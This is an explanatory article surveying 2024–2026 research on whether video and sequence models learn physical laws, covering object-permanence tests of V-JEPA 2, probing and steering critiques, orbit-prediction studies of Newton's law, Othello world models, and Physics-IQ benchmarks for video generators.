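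Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, devised a way to separate the two. They flipped videos from GRASP and IntPhys left to right, flipped them upside down, or played them backwards. All three changes preserve the basic statistics of motion. A left-right flip also preserves the physics, because a mirrored ball falls as a real one does. In upside-down videos, things fall upwards, and in reversed videos, a resting object can leap into the air. A model that had learned about gravity and momentum should therefore show more surprise at the upside-down and reversed videos than at the originals, but not at the mirrored ones.

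On GRASP, V-JEPA showed extra surprise at upside-down and reversed videos but not at mirrored ones, as a model that had learned physics should. On IntPhys, where it had scored 98 per cent, it did the opposite. Hu and colleagues presented this work in May 2026 as a conference abstract without detailed figures, so the size of the effects is unknown. The GRASP result is evidence in the model's favour, since motion statistics alone cannot explain it. The IntPhys result is not direct evidence about object permanence, because upside-down and reversed videos test gravity and momentum. But mirroring a video doesn't change its physics, so the model must be reacting to something else, and that reaction might also contribute to its surprise at impossible events.

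Magic tricks provide a more natural test, because people watch them to see their expectations violated. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) ran three sizes of V-JEPA 2 on three collections of filmed tricks that viewers had rated for surprise, and measured the model's prediction error in six ways. The error varied with the amount of movement in the picture and, once movement was accounted for, was unrelated to the moments that surprised people. This could mean that the model had no expectation about the hidden object, or that prediction error is a poor way to detect one. To find out which, Xie and Alanwar needed to examine what the model predicts about the hidden region.

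### What the predictor keeps of a hidden object

In their main experiment, published in October 2026, a ball moves at constant speed along a row of a simple animated scene. The researchers then hide the strip it is travelling along and prepare two versions of what happens inside the strip from then on. In one the ball continues, and in the other it has vanished. Every pixel outside the strip is the same in both.

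The encoder receives only the visible part of the video, and the predictor fills in summaries for the hidden strip. The researchers then compare this prediction with the encoder's own summaries of the two complete versions. If the prediction is closer to the version with the ball, they count the scene as "present". The share of 60 scenes that count as present, measured every 0.27 seconds, shows how long the prediction continues to contain the ball. They express how close the prediction is to each version as a signed distance:

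e = ( |ẑ − z_absent| − |ẑ − z_present| ) / |z_present − z_absent|

Here ẑ is the prediction, and z_present and z_absent are the summaries of the two versions. The value of e is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the version with the ball, −1 if it exactly matches the empty version, and 0 if it is equally far from both. Suppose the two versions are 10 units apart, and the prediction is 8 units from the one with the ball and 9 from the empty one. Then e is (9 − 8)/10, or 0.1, so the scene counts as present.

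For the medium-sized of the three V-JEPA 2 models, the ball counted as present in 92 per cent of scenes at the first measurement and 0 per cent at the next, 0.27 seconds later. The share fell from 58 to 0 per cent for the smallest model and from 98 to 17 per cent for the largest, so a bigger model did not solve the problem. The medium-sized model did better when the ball had stopped before disappearing. From about half a second on, its prediction contained the ball in 41 per cent of scenes on average, but a program that copied the last visible image would have scored 97 or 98 per cent.

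Part of the 0.92 is bias, because when the researchers hid the same strip but had never drawn a ball, 30 per cent of scenes still counted as present at the first measurement. The collapse came from a small change in the signed distance, which fell from +0.014 to −0.030, enough to move every scene across the threshold. With no ball ever drawn, the distance was −0.094. A trace of the ball therefore survived and remained detectable for the full three and a half seconds of the test, but it was too weak to make the prediction "present".

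A probe on the encoder's activations detected the ball with 100 per cent accuracy, even when the ball had a radius of only four pixels. In another version of the experiment, a box closed over the ball and carried it away. For three and a half seconds, a probe could tell from the encoder's summary of the box whether the ball was inside, with 91 to 100 per cent accuracy. When Xie and Alanwar applied the encoder's probe to the predictor's output, it found the ball in 2 per cent of scenes after half a second and in none after that. The encoder has an advantage because it processes all the frames of a clip together, including those from before the box closed, so it does not have to carry information about the ball from one clip to the next.

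Xie and Alanwar suggest that the predictor makes so little use of what the encoder provides because the training task allows a shortcut. V-JEPA 2's training usually hides a block of the picture in every frame, which the predictor can often fill in from its surroundings at the same moment, without using earlier frames. In one experiment that supports this, the ball reappeared in the last four frames, but the prediction for the gap barely changed except in the step right next to the reappearance. In another, the researchers also hid 90 per cent of the surroundings, as V-JEPA 2's training does. The medium-sized model then kept the moving ball in its predictions for 1.1 seconds, although the other two models still lost it almost at once.

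Predicting summaries does not always lead to the shortcut. After 16,000 further training steps on ordinary video with the usual kind of masks, the smallest model kept a moving ball in its predictions for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. In two of the three runs, it mostly placed the ball further along its path, as the curve-fitter in the rolling-ball example would. When some of the training masks instead hid a block of the frame from partway through a clip until the end, the model mostly placed the ball where it had last been visible. Neither habit is a general rule about hidden objects.

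Models with other designs had similar gaps. The pixel-predicting VideoMAE retained almost no information about a hidden ball. Cosmos-Predict1 retained information about a ball in a stationary box for more than two seconds, but not about one that a moving box carried away.

These measurements all come from very simple scenes with one style of animation and one speed, and Xie and Alanwar have not run the two-version test on real footage. They also did not test V-JEPA 2.1 or the version of V-JEPA 2 that plans robot actions. Their figures therefore describe only how the released models they tested behave under the masks they used. Even so, the method tests object permanence much more directly than a surprise score for a whole video can.

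### Does a model use the information that a probe can read?

The gap between encoder and predictor shows why a successful probe is not enough to meet Herrmann and Levinstein's use requirement. Researchers also have to edit the activations and check whether the output changes.

*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, May 2026) attempted this with VideoMAE. Alam first trained a linear probe to separate possible from impossible IntPhys videos using the activations at one of the network's 12 layers. The probe was right 70 per cent of the time at layer 5, the best layer. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The weights define a direction in the network's activations that runs from "possible" to "impossible". Alam added a multiple of this direction to the activations while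 the network processed a video. A moderate shift one way raised the probability of "impossible" to 1, and an equal shift the other way lowered it to 0.

Alam concludes that one can steer the physical reasoning of a video model. However, the "judgment" that changed was the probe's and not the network's. If h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant, the probe's total is w·h + b. Adding α times the direction w/|w| changes this total to

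w·h + b + α|w|

A positive α therefore always raises the probe's score, and a large enough α brings it close to 1. This follows from the algebra, so it would also hold for a probe trained on random labels.

Alam also reports that the same push had no effect from layer 6 onwards. The probe reads layer 5, and information in this network flows only forwards, so a change at layer 6 or later cannot reach it. The lack of effect is therefore not evidence, as Alam takes it to be, that the physics is located at layer 5 and earlier. A probe at the first layer was almost as accurate, at 69.8 per cent, which suggests that the layer 5 probe may rely on simple visual features.

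A better test would examine the network's own output. VideoMAE includes a decoder, a second network that reconstructs missing pixels. If pushing the activations towards "possible" made the decoder draw a hidden ball that it otherwise left out, that would show that the network uses the information. Alam leaves the decoder for future work.

### Can extra training install the expectation?

Xie and Alanwar left the encoder unchanged and trained only the predictor, for 3,000 steps, which is very few for such a model. The training animations showed a ball entering a box and the box later opening. The mask covered the inside of the open box, so the model had to predict what was there. When a ball had been inside a moving box, the prediction contained it in at most 5 per cent of scenes before this training and in 100 per cent afterwards, even when the box had stayed closed for almost three seconds.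 After training, the prediction contained no ball when none had gone in.

Part of this success was to be expected, because the test scenes came from the same animation program as the training scenes. With natural video as the background, the figure was between 85 and 97 per cent. In the hidden-strip test, the predictor continued to fill the earlier gap with a ball in most scenes for about a second and a half, even when the final frames showed that the ball had gone. Xie and Alanwar therefore describe what they installed as a prior, a default assumption that new evidence did not revise.

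The same training raised the model's score on the original IntPhys from 84.2 to 93.3 per cent. To test whether the model did better because it now expected hidden objects to persist, Xie and Alanwar trained further copies on similar animations but left out the masks that taught the model about containers.

| Training of the medium-sized V-JEPA 2 | IntPhys score (%) | Keeps a ball in a closed box? |
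|---|---|---|
| As released | 84.2 | No |
| Containers | 93.3 | Yes |
| Moving objects, no container masks | 94.3 | No |
| Nothing moves, no container masks | 93.8 | No |
| Objects jump at random in every frame, no container masks | 88.7 | No |

Training without container masks raised the score slightly more, though those models still lost track of a ball in a closed box. Training on animations in which objects jumped about at random still produced a gain almost half as large as the largest one. These animations could not teach the model that objects persist from frame to frame, so simply getting used to animated scenes seems to have helped.

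A model can improve on IntPhys without learning to expect that objects persist, and it can also learn a form of that expectation and do much worse. The second result occurred with a model trained on videos of real hands closing over a coin. In a small set of new clips, it correctly distinguished hands that still held the coin from hands that had held it earlier and from hands that never had, but its IntPhys score dropped to around 30 per cent, well below chance.

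The IntPhys results depend on how researchers combine surprise scores. Xie and Alanwar's version of the method that Garrido and colleagues used gave the released model only 70 per cent, far below published results for V-JEPA models, and the ranking of the training methods changed with the scoring method. This limits the comparison with earlier papers and gives reason to doubt that IntPhys is a dependable measure of object permanence. On IntPhys 2, the container training made no difference, and the scores stayed between about 51 and 54 per cent.

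*Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a larger project that trained a model on many kinds of scene at once and included solidity. The team designed 150 types of three-dimensional animation, many based on infant experiments, and produced 10,000 variations of each. Ninety types concern permanence, such as balls rolling through tunnels or cups changing places. The other 60 concern solidity, such as a ball meeting a hole too small for it. Each animation stops just before the crucial event, and a video generator has to continue it.

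Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a generator with 16 billion parameters on these 1.5 million animations and compared it with 13 other systems. Twenty people watched pairs of continuations, without knowing which system had made them, and chose the better one. From 361 choices, the researchers calculated Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The fine-tuned model came third of the 14, with a rating of 1679.5. It was the best of the systems that directly extend a clip, and its lead of more than 220 points over the next one corresponds to winning about 78 per cent of direct comparisons.

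The failures of the other systems closely resemble those in Xie and Alanwar's box experiment. In one test, three cups stand on a turntable with a ball under the front one, and the turntable then rotates 180 degrees. Seedance 2.5, a commercial generator, rotated the cups correctly but then showed the ball under the cup now at the front. In another test, a ball rolls towards a hole half as wide as the ball. Seedance 2.5 and both top-rated systems showed it passing straight through, while the fine-tuned model showed it stopping.

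The training seems to have worked better for permanence than for solidity. The fine-tuned model ranked first or third in each of the three permanence categories. In the solidity categories, it ranked second for objects that lose their support, fifth for obstacles and eighth for collisions. This fits the earlier results for V-JEPA, which also did worst when objects interacted.

It is hard to judge how much of the model's success comes from the training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the rival systems differ from it in design as well as in data, and they did not compare it with the same model without fine-tuning. Raters chose which of two videos they preferred, considering the written prompt and natural motion as well as permanence, so the ratings do not measure how often any system gets the physics right. The test scenes also came from the same 150 types of animation as the model's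 training data, a match that none of the other 13 systems had. To find out whether the model has learned that solid things block one another, or only how these 150 types of scene end, researchers would need to leave whole types out of the training and test it on those.

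## Does accurate prediction teach a model the law behind the data?

Kepler's ellipses predict the planets' positions, while Newton's law of gravitation also covers the paths of cannonballs, the tides and satellite launches (MIT, *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, 2025). Several groups have trained neural networks to predict orbits and then checked whether the networks rely on anything like Newton's law. The networks predict orbits very well but mostly fail to apply the law to new questions. Researchers disagree about the cause and about whether the best-known test damages the knowledge it is meant to detect.

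### What a force law adds to an ellipse

Describing a planet's orbit as an ellipse already goes beyond fitting a curve to past observations, because it treats the observed positions as consequences of a path through space. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) compares two versions of an imaginary machine that outputs a planet's place in the sky for any date. One draws smooth curves through the recorded positions. The other calculates where the planet is on its ellipse from a few quantities, such as the orbit's period, elongation and orientation, then works out where it would appear in the sky.

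Newton's law concerns the force that produces the path:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong. Under this law an orbit can be an ellipse, a parabola or a hyperbola, depending on the body's starting position and velocity, so the law also covers a comet that passes the Sun once and never returns. It applies to systems that nobody has observed, too. For example, if the Sun had twice its mass, a planet at Earth's distance would complete an orbit in about eight and a half months, which can't be worked out from the shape of Earth's orbit.

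*Constructive Euclidean Proofs of the Equivalence Between Keplerian Orbits and Newton's Inverse-Square* (2026) describes how Newton argued from the orbit to the force and from the force to the orbit. Accurate records of orbits therefore contain enough information to find the law, but a network trained only to continue those records won't necessarily find it.

### A test of how a model extrapolates

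Vafa and colleagues published their test, the inductive bias probe, in July 2025. An inductive bias is the kind of pattern a learner tends to assume when it extrapolates from little data. The test looks for this bias in a model's behaviour and, despite being called a probe, does not read the network's activations. Researchers create many small datasets in which the output depends only on the true state. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each dataset and compare the copies' predictions for new inputs. If the model organises the world by its true state, two inputs in the same state should get the same answer, and inputs in different states should often get different ones.

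For a world with a limited number of states and outputs of 0 or 1, the test gives two scores:

R-IB = average of 1[m(x) = m(x′)] over pairs where φ(x) = φ(x′)

D-IB = 1 − average of 1[m(x) = m(x′)] over pairs where φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

Here m is a fine-tuned copy of the model and φ(x) is the state of input x. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Both averages run over all the datasets. R-IB measures whether the model treats inputs with the same state alike, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes inputs with different states.

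Suppose a counter starts at position 1 on a line of five positions. R moves it one place to the right, L moves it one place to the left, and S leaves it where it is. The model's input is a list of moves, and the state is the counter's final position. In dataset 1, the correct output is 0 for position 2 and 1 for position 3. Dataset 2 reverses the outputs. A flawed model might give these answers:

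| Moves | Final position | Answer after dataset 1 | Answer after dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| R R L | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| R R | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| R S R | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The two same-state pairs, each tested on two datasets, give four comparisons. The answers agree in three, so R-IB is 3/4, or 0.75. The four different-state pairs give eight comparisons. The answers agree in two, both after dataset 2, so D-IB is 1 − 2/8, also 0.75. A perfect model would score 1 on both. A model that always answered 0 would score 1 on R-IB but 0 on D-IB, so both scores are needed. In the real experiments the outputs are random, and different states often have the same output. Vafa and colleagues therefore report rescaled scores, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

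Orbits have infinitely many possible states, so the test for orbits compares the model with an oracle, a program that receives the true state as its input. If the oracle's outputs for two inputs stay close across the datasets, the model's outputs should too.

### Accurate orbits, meaningless forces

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded each body's coordinates at intervals of a week or six months. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next entry in these records, using 109 million parameters and 20 billion tokens of training data. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means a perfect fit. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had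 not moved.

The inductive bias probe gave a very different result. The researchers made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which each output was a simple function of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. After fine-tuning, the transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

The researchers then tested the transformer directly on the force of gravity. They fine-tuned it on the planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and its predictions for the other points were poor. Next they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. To see what law its predictions implied, they used symbolic regression, which searches combinations of simple functions for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They repeated the search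 on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance, and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

As a control, they ran the same search on an oracle that copied the answers of the two most similar known states. It recovered Newton's law from all five samples, so the method does find the law when the predictions follow it. The transformer's fine-tuned predictions therefore did not follow the inverse-square law. This doesn't mean the transformer contains five laws of its own, because symbolic regression returns a formula for any set of numbers. If the numbers fit no simple law, the formula will be odd and will change from sample to sample.

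An easier version of the experiment also produced the wrong force law. The researchers trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, fine-tuned it on two points from each orbit, and had it fill in the rest of the same orbit, so the masses were the same in the training and test points. The implied law was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, in which force correctly weakens with distance, but much too fast at long range.

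All of these networks were trained only on coordinates. A language model's training data also includes many statements of Newton's law, so the paper's appendix tests whether such a model recognises that the law applies. Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 moments, with an unlabelled "outcome" for ten of them, and asked for the missing outcomes. They told the models that the planet was orbiting a sun, but not that the outcomes were the strength of the gravitational force. Within one system, the force multiplied by the squared distance is constant, so a short formula gives the missing values. Most of the predictions were still poor. The test used only five solar systems, one style of prompt and models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about language models in general and no evidence about the latest ones.

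### Othello and a walk along a line

Earlier work on the board game Othello had been more encouraging. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) introduced the network described in the first section, whose activations revealed the state of the board. After the network was trained on 20 million random games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time. To check for memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

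Linear probes made errors on at least a fifth of the squares in that study, and only a probe with an extra layer could recover the board accurately. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that a linear probe is enough if it labels each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of by colour. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models and reported up to 99 per cent accuracy in recovering the board layout.

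Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on Othello and on the walk along a line. One was an LSTM, an older type that updates a running summary after each token. All five chose legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time, but their inductive bias scores were much less impressive.

| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
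| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

The networks tended to confuse states that allow the same legal moves. On a line of five positions, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves, so a network can predict legal moves perfectly without distinguishing these positions. Two different Othello boards can also allow the same moves. The transformer's D-IB on Othello was 0.63 for pairs of boards with different legal moves but only 0.46 for pairs with the same ones. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the right moves. Training had rewarded the network for predicting legal moves, and it had retained about as much information about the board as that required.

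The two Othello scores warrant some caution, because they don't reflect something useful that the trained transformer had evidently learned about the board from moves. A transformer that had not been trained on any games scored better than the trained one. Yet when the researchers fine-tuned both to judge whether black or white had more pieces on the board, the trained transformer was right 96 per cent of the time and the untrained one 75 per cent.

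*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) suggests how a network can contain the full state and still behave as if it did not. The researchers trained small transformers on random walks on a square grid that had to end at a set place after 20 steps. The early layers encoded the walker's position and the elapsed time, in nearly the same form for three versions of the task. By the last layer, the network had converted this into the odds of each next step, which contain less information. If something similar happens with Othello, as it may, a probe on a middle layer would find the whole board, while a new task that starts from the last layer would mostly get the legal moves. Recurrent networks, a family that includes the LSTM, predicted the grid walks just as well without such a separate stage.

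### Did the coordinates hide the law?

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, February 2026) traced the failure on orbits to how Vafa and colleagues set up the training. Other networks had already recovered the law of gravity from orbits, but they had Newton's laws of motion built into their design. Liu and colleagues wanted to know how little help an ordinary transformer needs to do the same.

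Their first objection concerns the coordinates. Vafa and colleagues divided each axis into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 astronomical units wide (one unit is the distance from Earth to the Sun), and gave every bin its own token. The network represents each token as a list of 768 numbers, which are random when training starts, so bin 3,500 is initially no more similar to bin 3,501 than to bin 12. The network has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours before it can work out the distance r in Newton's law.

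Liu and colleagues examined the token lists of the trained transformer and searched for a direction along which the bins lined up in their true order. The best fit had an R² of 0.86. The rough order was right, but fine detail was missing, and points on a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds. In smaller experiments with sine waves, they found that the error in the map followed a simple formula:

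1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Keeping the map equally good when the number of bins doubles takes about 2.2 times as many training tokens. With 7,000 bins, the map's improvement slowed markedly as the data grew, so more data alone might not have solved the problem.

This shows that the network started with a poor map, but it may still have had a usable one. A network that predicts orbits with an R² above 0.9999 must handle distances somehow. Liu and colleagues accept that the network could store the map in a form that a linear fit would miss.

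Liu and colleagues first replaced the tokens with the coordinates themselves. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. The likely reason, according to Liu and colleagues, is that small errors grow when a network feeds its own predictions back in as inputs, and the simulated planet soon falls into the star or flies away. Tokens limit these errors because they round each prediction to the centre of a bin.

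The second change deals with these growing errors. During training, the researchers added random noise to the past positions but kept the exact next position as the target, so the network learned to correct for flawed inputs. In their notation, training minimises

L = Σ | rᵢ₊₁ − f(rᵢ + σεᵢ, …, r₀ + σε₀) |²

where rᵢ is the planet's position at step i, f is the network, ε is random noise and σ sets its strength. A moderate amount of noise worked best. With it, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than tokens at every amount of training data, even when the researchers chose the best number of bins for the tokens.

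### How much of the past should the network see?

The improved network still did not rely mainly on forces. The third change was to shorten its context, the stretch of past positions it can use, from 100 positions to two. Newton's laws suggest this choice. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t+Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t−Δt) − GM Δt² r(t) / |r(t)|³

where M is the star's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the last term adds the star's pull. The calculation needs two positions and nothing earlier. With 100 positions, on the other hand, a network can work out the whole ellipse and follow it.

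Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for both solutions. One set tested for the strength and direction of the force, and the other for the dimensions of the ellipse and a vector that gives its elongation and orientation.

| Past positions available | Fit for the force (R²) | Fit for the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Contexts of intermediate length gave intermediate results. The network with the longer context also predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. A developer who chose between the networks by prediction error would therefore pick the one that fits an ellipse. Better prediction here went with less reliance on forces, which may be the paper's most important finding on whether accurate prediction leads to the law.

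It is less clear that the short-context network discovered Newton's law. Rearranging the formula above gives the star's pull as the predicted position, minus twice the current position, plus the previous position, all divided by Δt². A linear probe can do this sum, so an accurate prediction from two positions almost guarantees that a probe can read the force's components, whether or not the network calculates a force as a separate step. The strength of the force is better evidence, because no such sum produces it.

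Liu and colleagues also gave every star the same mass. A star's mass can't be inferred from two positions, so a network with this context could not have predicted the orbits in the 2025 experiment, where the stars ranged from half to five times the Sun's mass. Their work therefore did not test how force depends on mass, which is half of Newton's law. They also did not apply the inductive bias probe to their networks, and they only speculate that the networks would perform better in unfamiliar situations. They chose a context of two because they already knew the form of the law. Someone studying an unknown phenomenon would have to try several context lengths and would need some measure other than prediction error to choose between them.

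### Did the test erase what it was looking for?

Another objection, also from February 2026, is that fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to measure. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size. They left the network unchanged and trained a linear probe to read the force from one of its later layers. They then tested the probe on 50 sets of orbits outside the training range:

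| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning of the whole network | 0.05 |

After fine-tuning, the deeper layers had lost information about the planet's speed and its distance from the star, but kept information about mass. Internò and colleagues attribute the loss to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the mass of the Sun. They conclude that the network had learned the physics and that the test overwrote it.

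The first half of that conclusion is partly right. The later layers clearly contain much more information about the force than the raw positions do, despite the 7,000 bins that Liu and colleagues criticise. But a correlation of 0.91 accounts for only about 83 per cent of the variation, and the probe's predictions were off by about a quarter on average. The researchers also chose the layer using its results on the same 50 test sets, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is. Symbolic regression on the probe's output produced a 1/r² term plus a leftover term involving distance and mass. In Newton's law the masses multiply 1/r², so this expression approximates part of the law.

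Narrow data can also explain only some of the failures. It could explain the failure on our own solar system, which has a single star, but not the five meaningless formulas, which came from another dataset in which Vafa and colleagues had varied the star's mass.

Both groups can be right, because they measured different things. The probe showed that the network contains information about the force, while fine-tuning showed that the network did not use that information when it had to learn a related task from a few examples. The fine-tuning result matters more to someone who wants to use a model on new problems. But fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulated supernova, the original network predicted badly and the linear probe found almost nothing, yet Internò and colleagues got a correlation of 0.71 by fine-tuning the whole network, presumably because it learned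 the answer during fine-tuning.

Christou, Kar and colleagues ran a further check in *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (November 2026). They kept the 7,000 bins and next-token prediction, and fine-tuned with 25 force values per orbit for 1,000 steps, a tenth as many steps as in the 2025 solar system test. They scored the direction of the predicted force by the cosine of its angle to the true force, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. An ordinary transformer averaged 0.34 over the eight planets at two time intervals, which corresponds to an error of about 70 degrees. The failure therefore does not depend on the longer fine-tuning.

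The average rose to 0.54, or about 57 degrees, when Christou and colleagues changed the original training in two ways. They trained the network to predict each planet's movement relative to its star, and to predict how its own internal representation of a planet would change as the planet moved. It did better than the ordinary transformer in 13 of the 16 cases, and kept its advantage when the researchers doubled the star's mass without further fine-tuning. Using bins therefore doesn't rule out progress, but this network was still far from Newton's law, and the force results come from a single training run.

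Similar gaps occur in systems that choose actions. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied three leading designs on simple simulated tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum. They call a model faithful if its internal state captures the full physical state and predicting the next internal state gives the same result as observing the next moment and encoding it. None of the systems met this standard. Some that learned from images earned high rewards even though their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps. For one design, TD-MPC2, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the parts that had learned which actions earn rewards and planned with its internal predictions alone. Performance then fell sharply on the two tasks where those predictions were worst. In a version of TD-MPC2 that received the true physical state as input, reward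 did not correlate with the accuracy of internal predictions across 30 tasks.

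## Do video generators follow the laws of motion?

Video generators learn from images of the world instead of lists of coordinates, and some developers expect them to become simulators of the physical world. In tests up to late 2026, released generators often produced realistic images of physically wrong events. But after extra training on a few thousand suitable videos, several closely reproduced the motion of a pendulum, including an effect that is barely visible in the training data.

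OpenAI made the best-known claim in 2024, when it introduced its video generator Sora and called scaling up such models "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is much more than a text-to-video generator*, OpenAI acknowledged at the time that Sora modelled breaking glass incorrectly, that food did not always change when someone ate it, and that objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. OpenAI thought that further scaling could solve these problems.

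Bingyi Kang and colleagues tested that idea in the same year, in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They used a simple two-dimensional simulator and set the size, mass and starting velocity of each object, so they knew exactly which cases the training had covered. According to the summary by Shen, Xiong and colleagues in *PHANTOM* (2026), a larger model or dataset was not enough to produce general laws, and the models handled unfamiliar cases by "case-based imitation", which means they copied the nearest case in the training data, like the matcher in the rolling-ball example. The study was good evidence against relying on scale alone, but it describes the models of 2024. In November 2026, researchers looked for the same copying in newer, pretrained generators and did not find it.

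### Realistic pictures of wrong events

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, by Motamed, Culp and colleagues, introduces Physics-IQ, a benchmark of real footage. The team carried out 66 small experiments twice each, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, and filmed every run from three angles, which gave 396 eight-second videos. A generator receives the first three seconds of a video, or only the last frame of that clip, usually with a caption, and has to produce the next five seconds.

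Four measurements compare the generated video with the real one. The simplest uses maps of where anything moved:

overlap = area with movement in both videos / area with movement in either video

Suppose the real dominoes fall across 100 squares of the picture, and the generated ones fall across the same 100 and another 50, because the chain continues past the duck. The overlap is 100/150, or 0.67. A second measurement compares the maps frame by frame, so correct movement at the wrong time scores low. A third accounts for how much movement occurs at each place, and the fourth is the average squared difference between pixels. The researchers combined the four and scaled the total so that a second real take of the same experiment would score 100.

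They tested six generators available in 2024, two of them in two versions. The best, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5 when given several frames and 20.3 when given one. Lumiere also did better with several frames, scoring 23.0 against 19.0 with one. Sora, which received one frame, came last with 10.0.

To measure realism, the researchers showed Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of real and generated videos and asked which was generated. It identified Sora's videos 55.6 per cent of the time, close to guessing, and those of every other model at least 74.8 per cent of the time. Sora, the most realistic generator by this measure, had the lowest physics score. Across all eight versions, realism and physics score had a correlation of −0.46, which was not statistically significant. Without Sora, the published scores give a correlation of about +0.2. The data show that a generator's realism is a poor guide to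 how well it follows physics, but not that realism makes the physics worse.

A video can look realistic in every frame and still show a physically impossible sequence. When a burning match was about to enter water, Runway's Gen 3 produced a photorealistic scene in which a candle appeared and lit up. But part of Sora's low score has little to do with mechanics, because Sora often cut to another shot when the prompt asked for a fixed camera, and the overlap measurements treat such cuts as movement. Viewers still broadly agreed with the ranking. Shown lightly blurred videos of 25 scenarios, they found VideoPoet's version more plausible than Sora's in 19 of them.

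### What changed when researchers corrected the test

*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, June 2026) audited the benchmark. Of the 198 videos that generators have to continue, 69 had unclear prompts and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. One prompt described a tennis ball rolling out of a pipe towards a rubber duck but gave no indication of the ball's speed, so a generator could reasonably have the ball stop before reaching the duck.

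The researchers rewrote the prompts in the format that each developer recommends and removed the stray movement from the comparison. They also scored each video separately, dividing its result on each measurement by what a second real take would achieve and capping the ratio at 1. These are the scores of six generators before and after all three changes:

| Generator | Original test | Verified test |
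|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |

Better prompts alone doubled Sora 2's original score to 25.3, largely because the camera moved less. Wan 2.2 dropped from first place to third, partly because some of its earlier score had come from matching stray movement. The original test's ranking therefore partly reflected how well each generator handled badly written prompts.

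Sora 2 also scored 42.8 in a single run in October 2025, soon after its release, using the original prompts and scoring method. By December it scored 13.5 on the same test. OpenAI can change a closed system without notice, so a score describes the product only at the time of testing.

The best scores have since risen. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) reports that a 16-billion-parameter generator with an added physics component scores 43.6 on the verified test when it starts from an image and 45.1 when it starts from video. Rädsch and colleagues put the record on the original test at 62.6, for a method that uses a latent predictor to improve a generator's output. None of these scores is the percentage of events that a generator gets right. A generator also loses points for a continuation that is physically possible but differs from the one the researchers filmed.

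### Several laws at once, and real footage

A low Physics-IQ score doesn't show whether a generator misread the scene, lacked the relevant law or failed to apply it. *Apple-π* (July 2026) tries to distinguish these failures with 400 cases from classical mechanics. The first frame labels quantities such as masses, speeds and angles next to the objects they describe. In each case, the model must copy the labels, isolate the objects, choose the right formula from four, show where everything will be at a given moment, and generate the full motion. Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers, and the researchers also compared the objects' positions with those calculated from the laws of mechanics.

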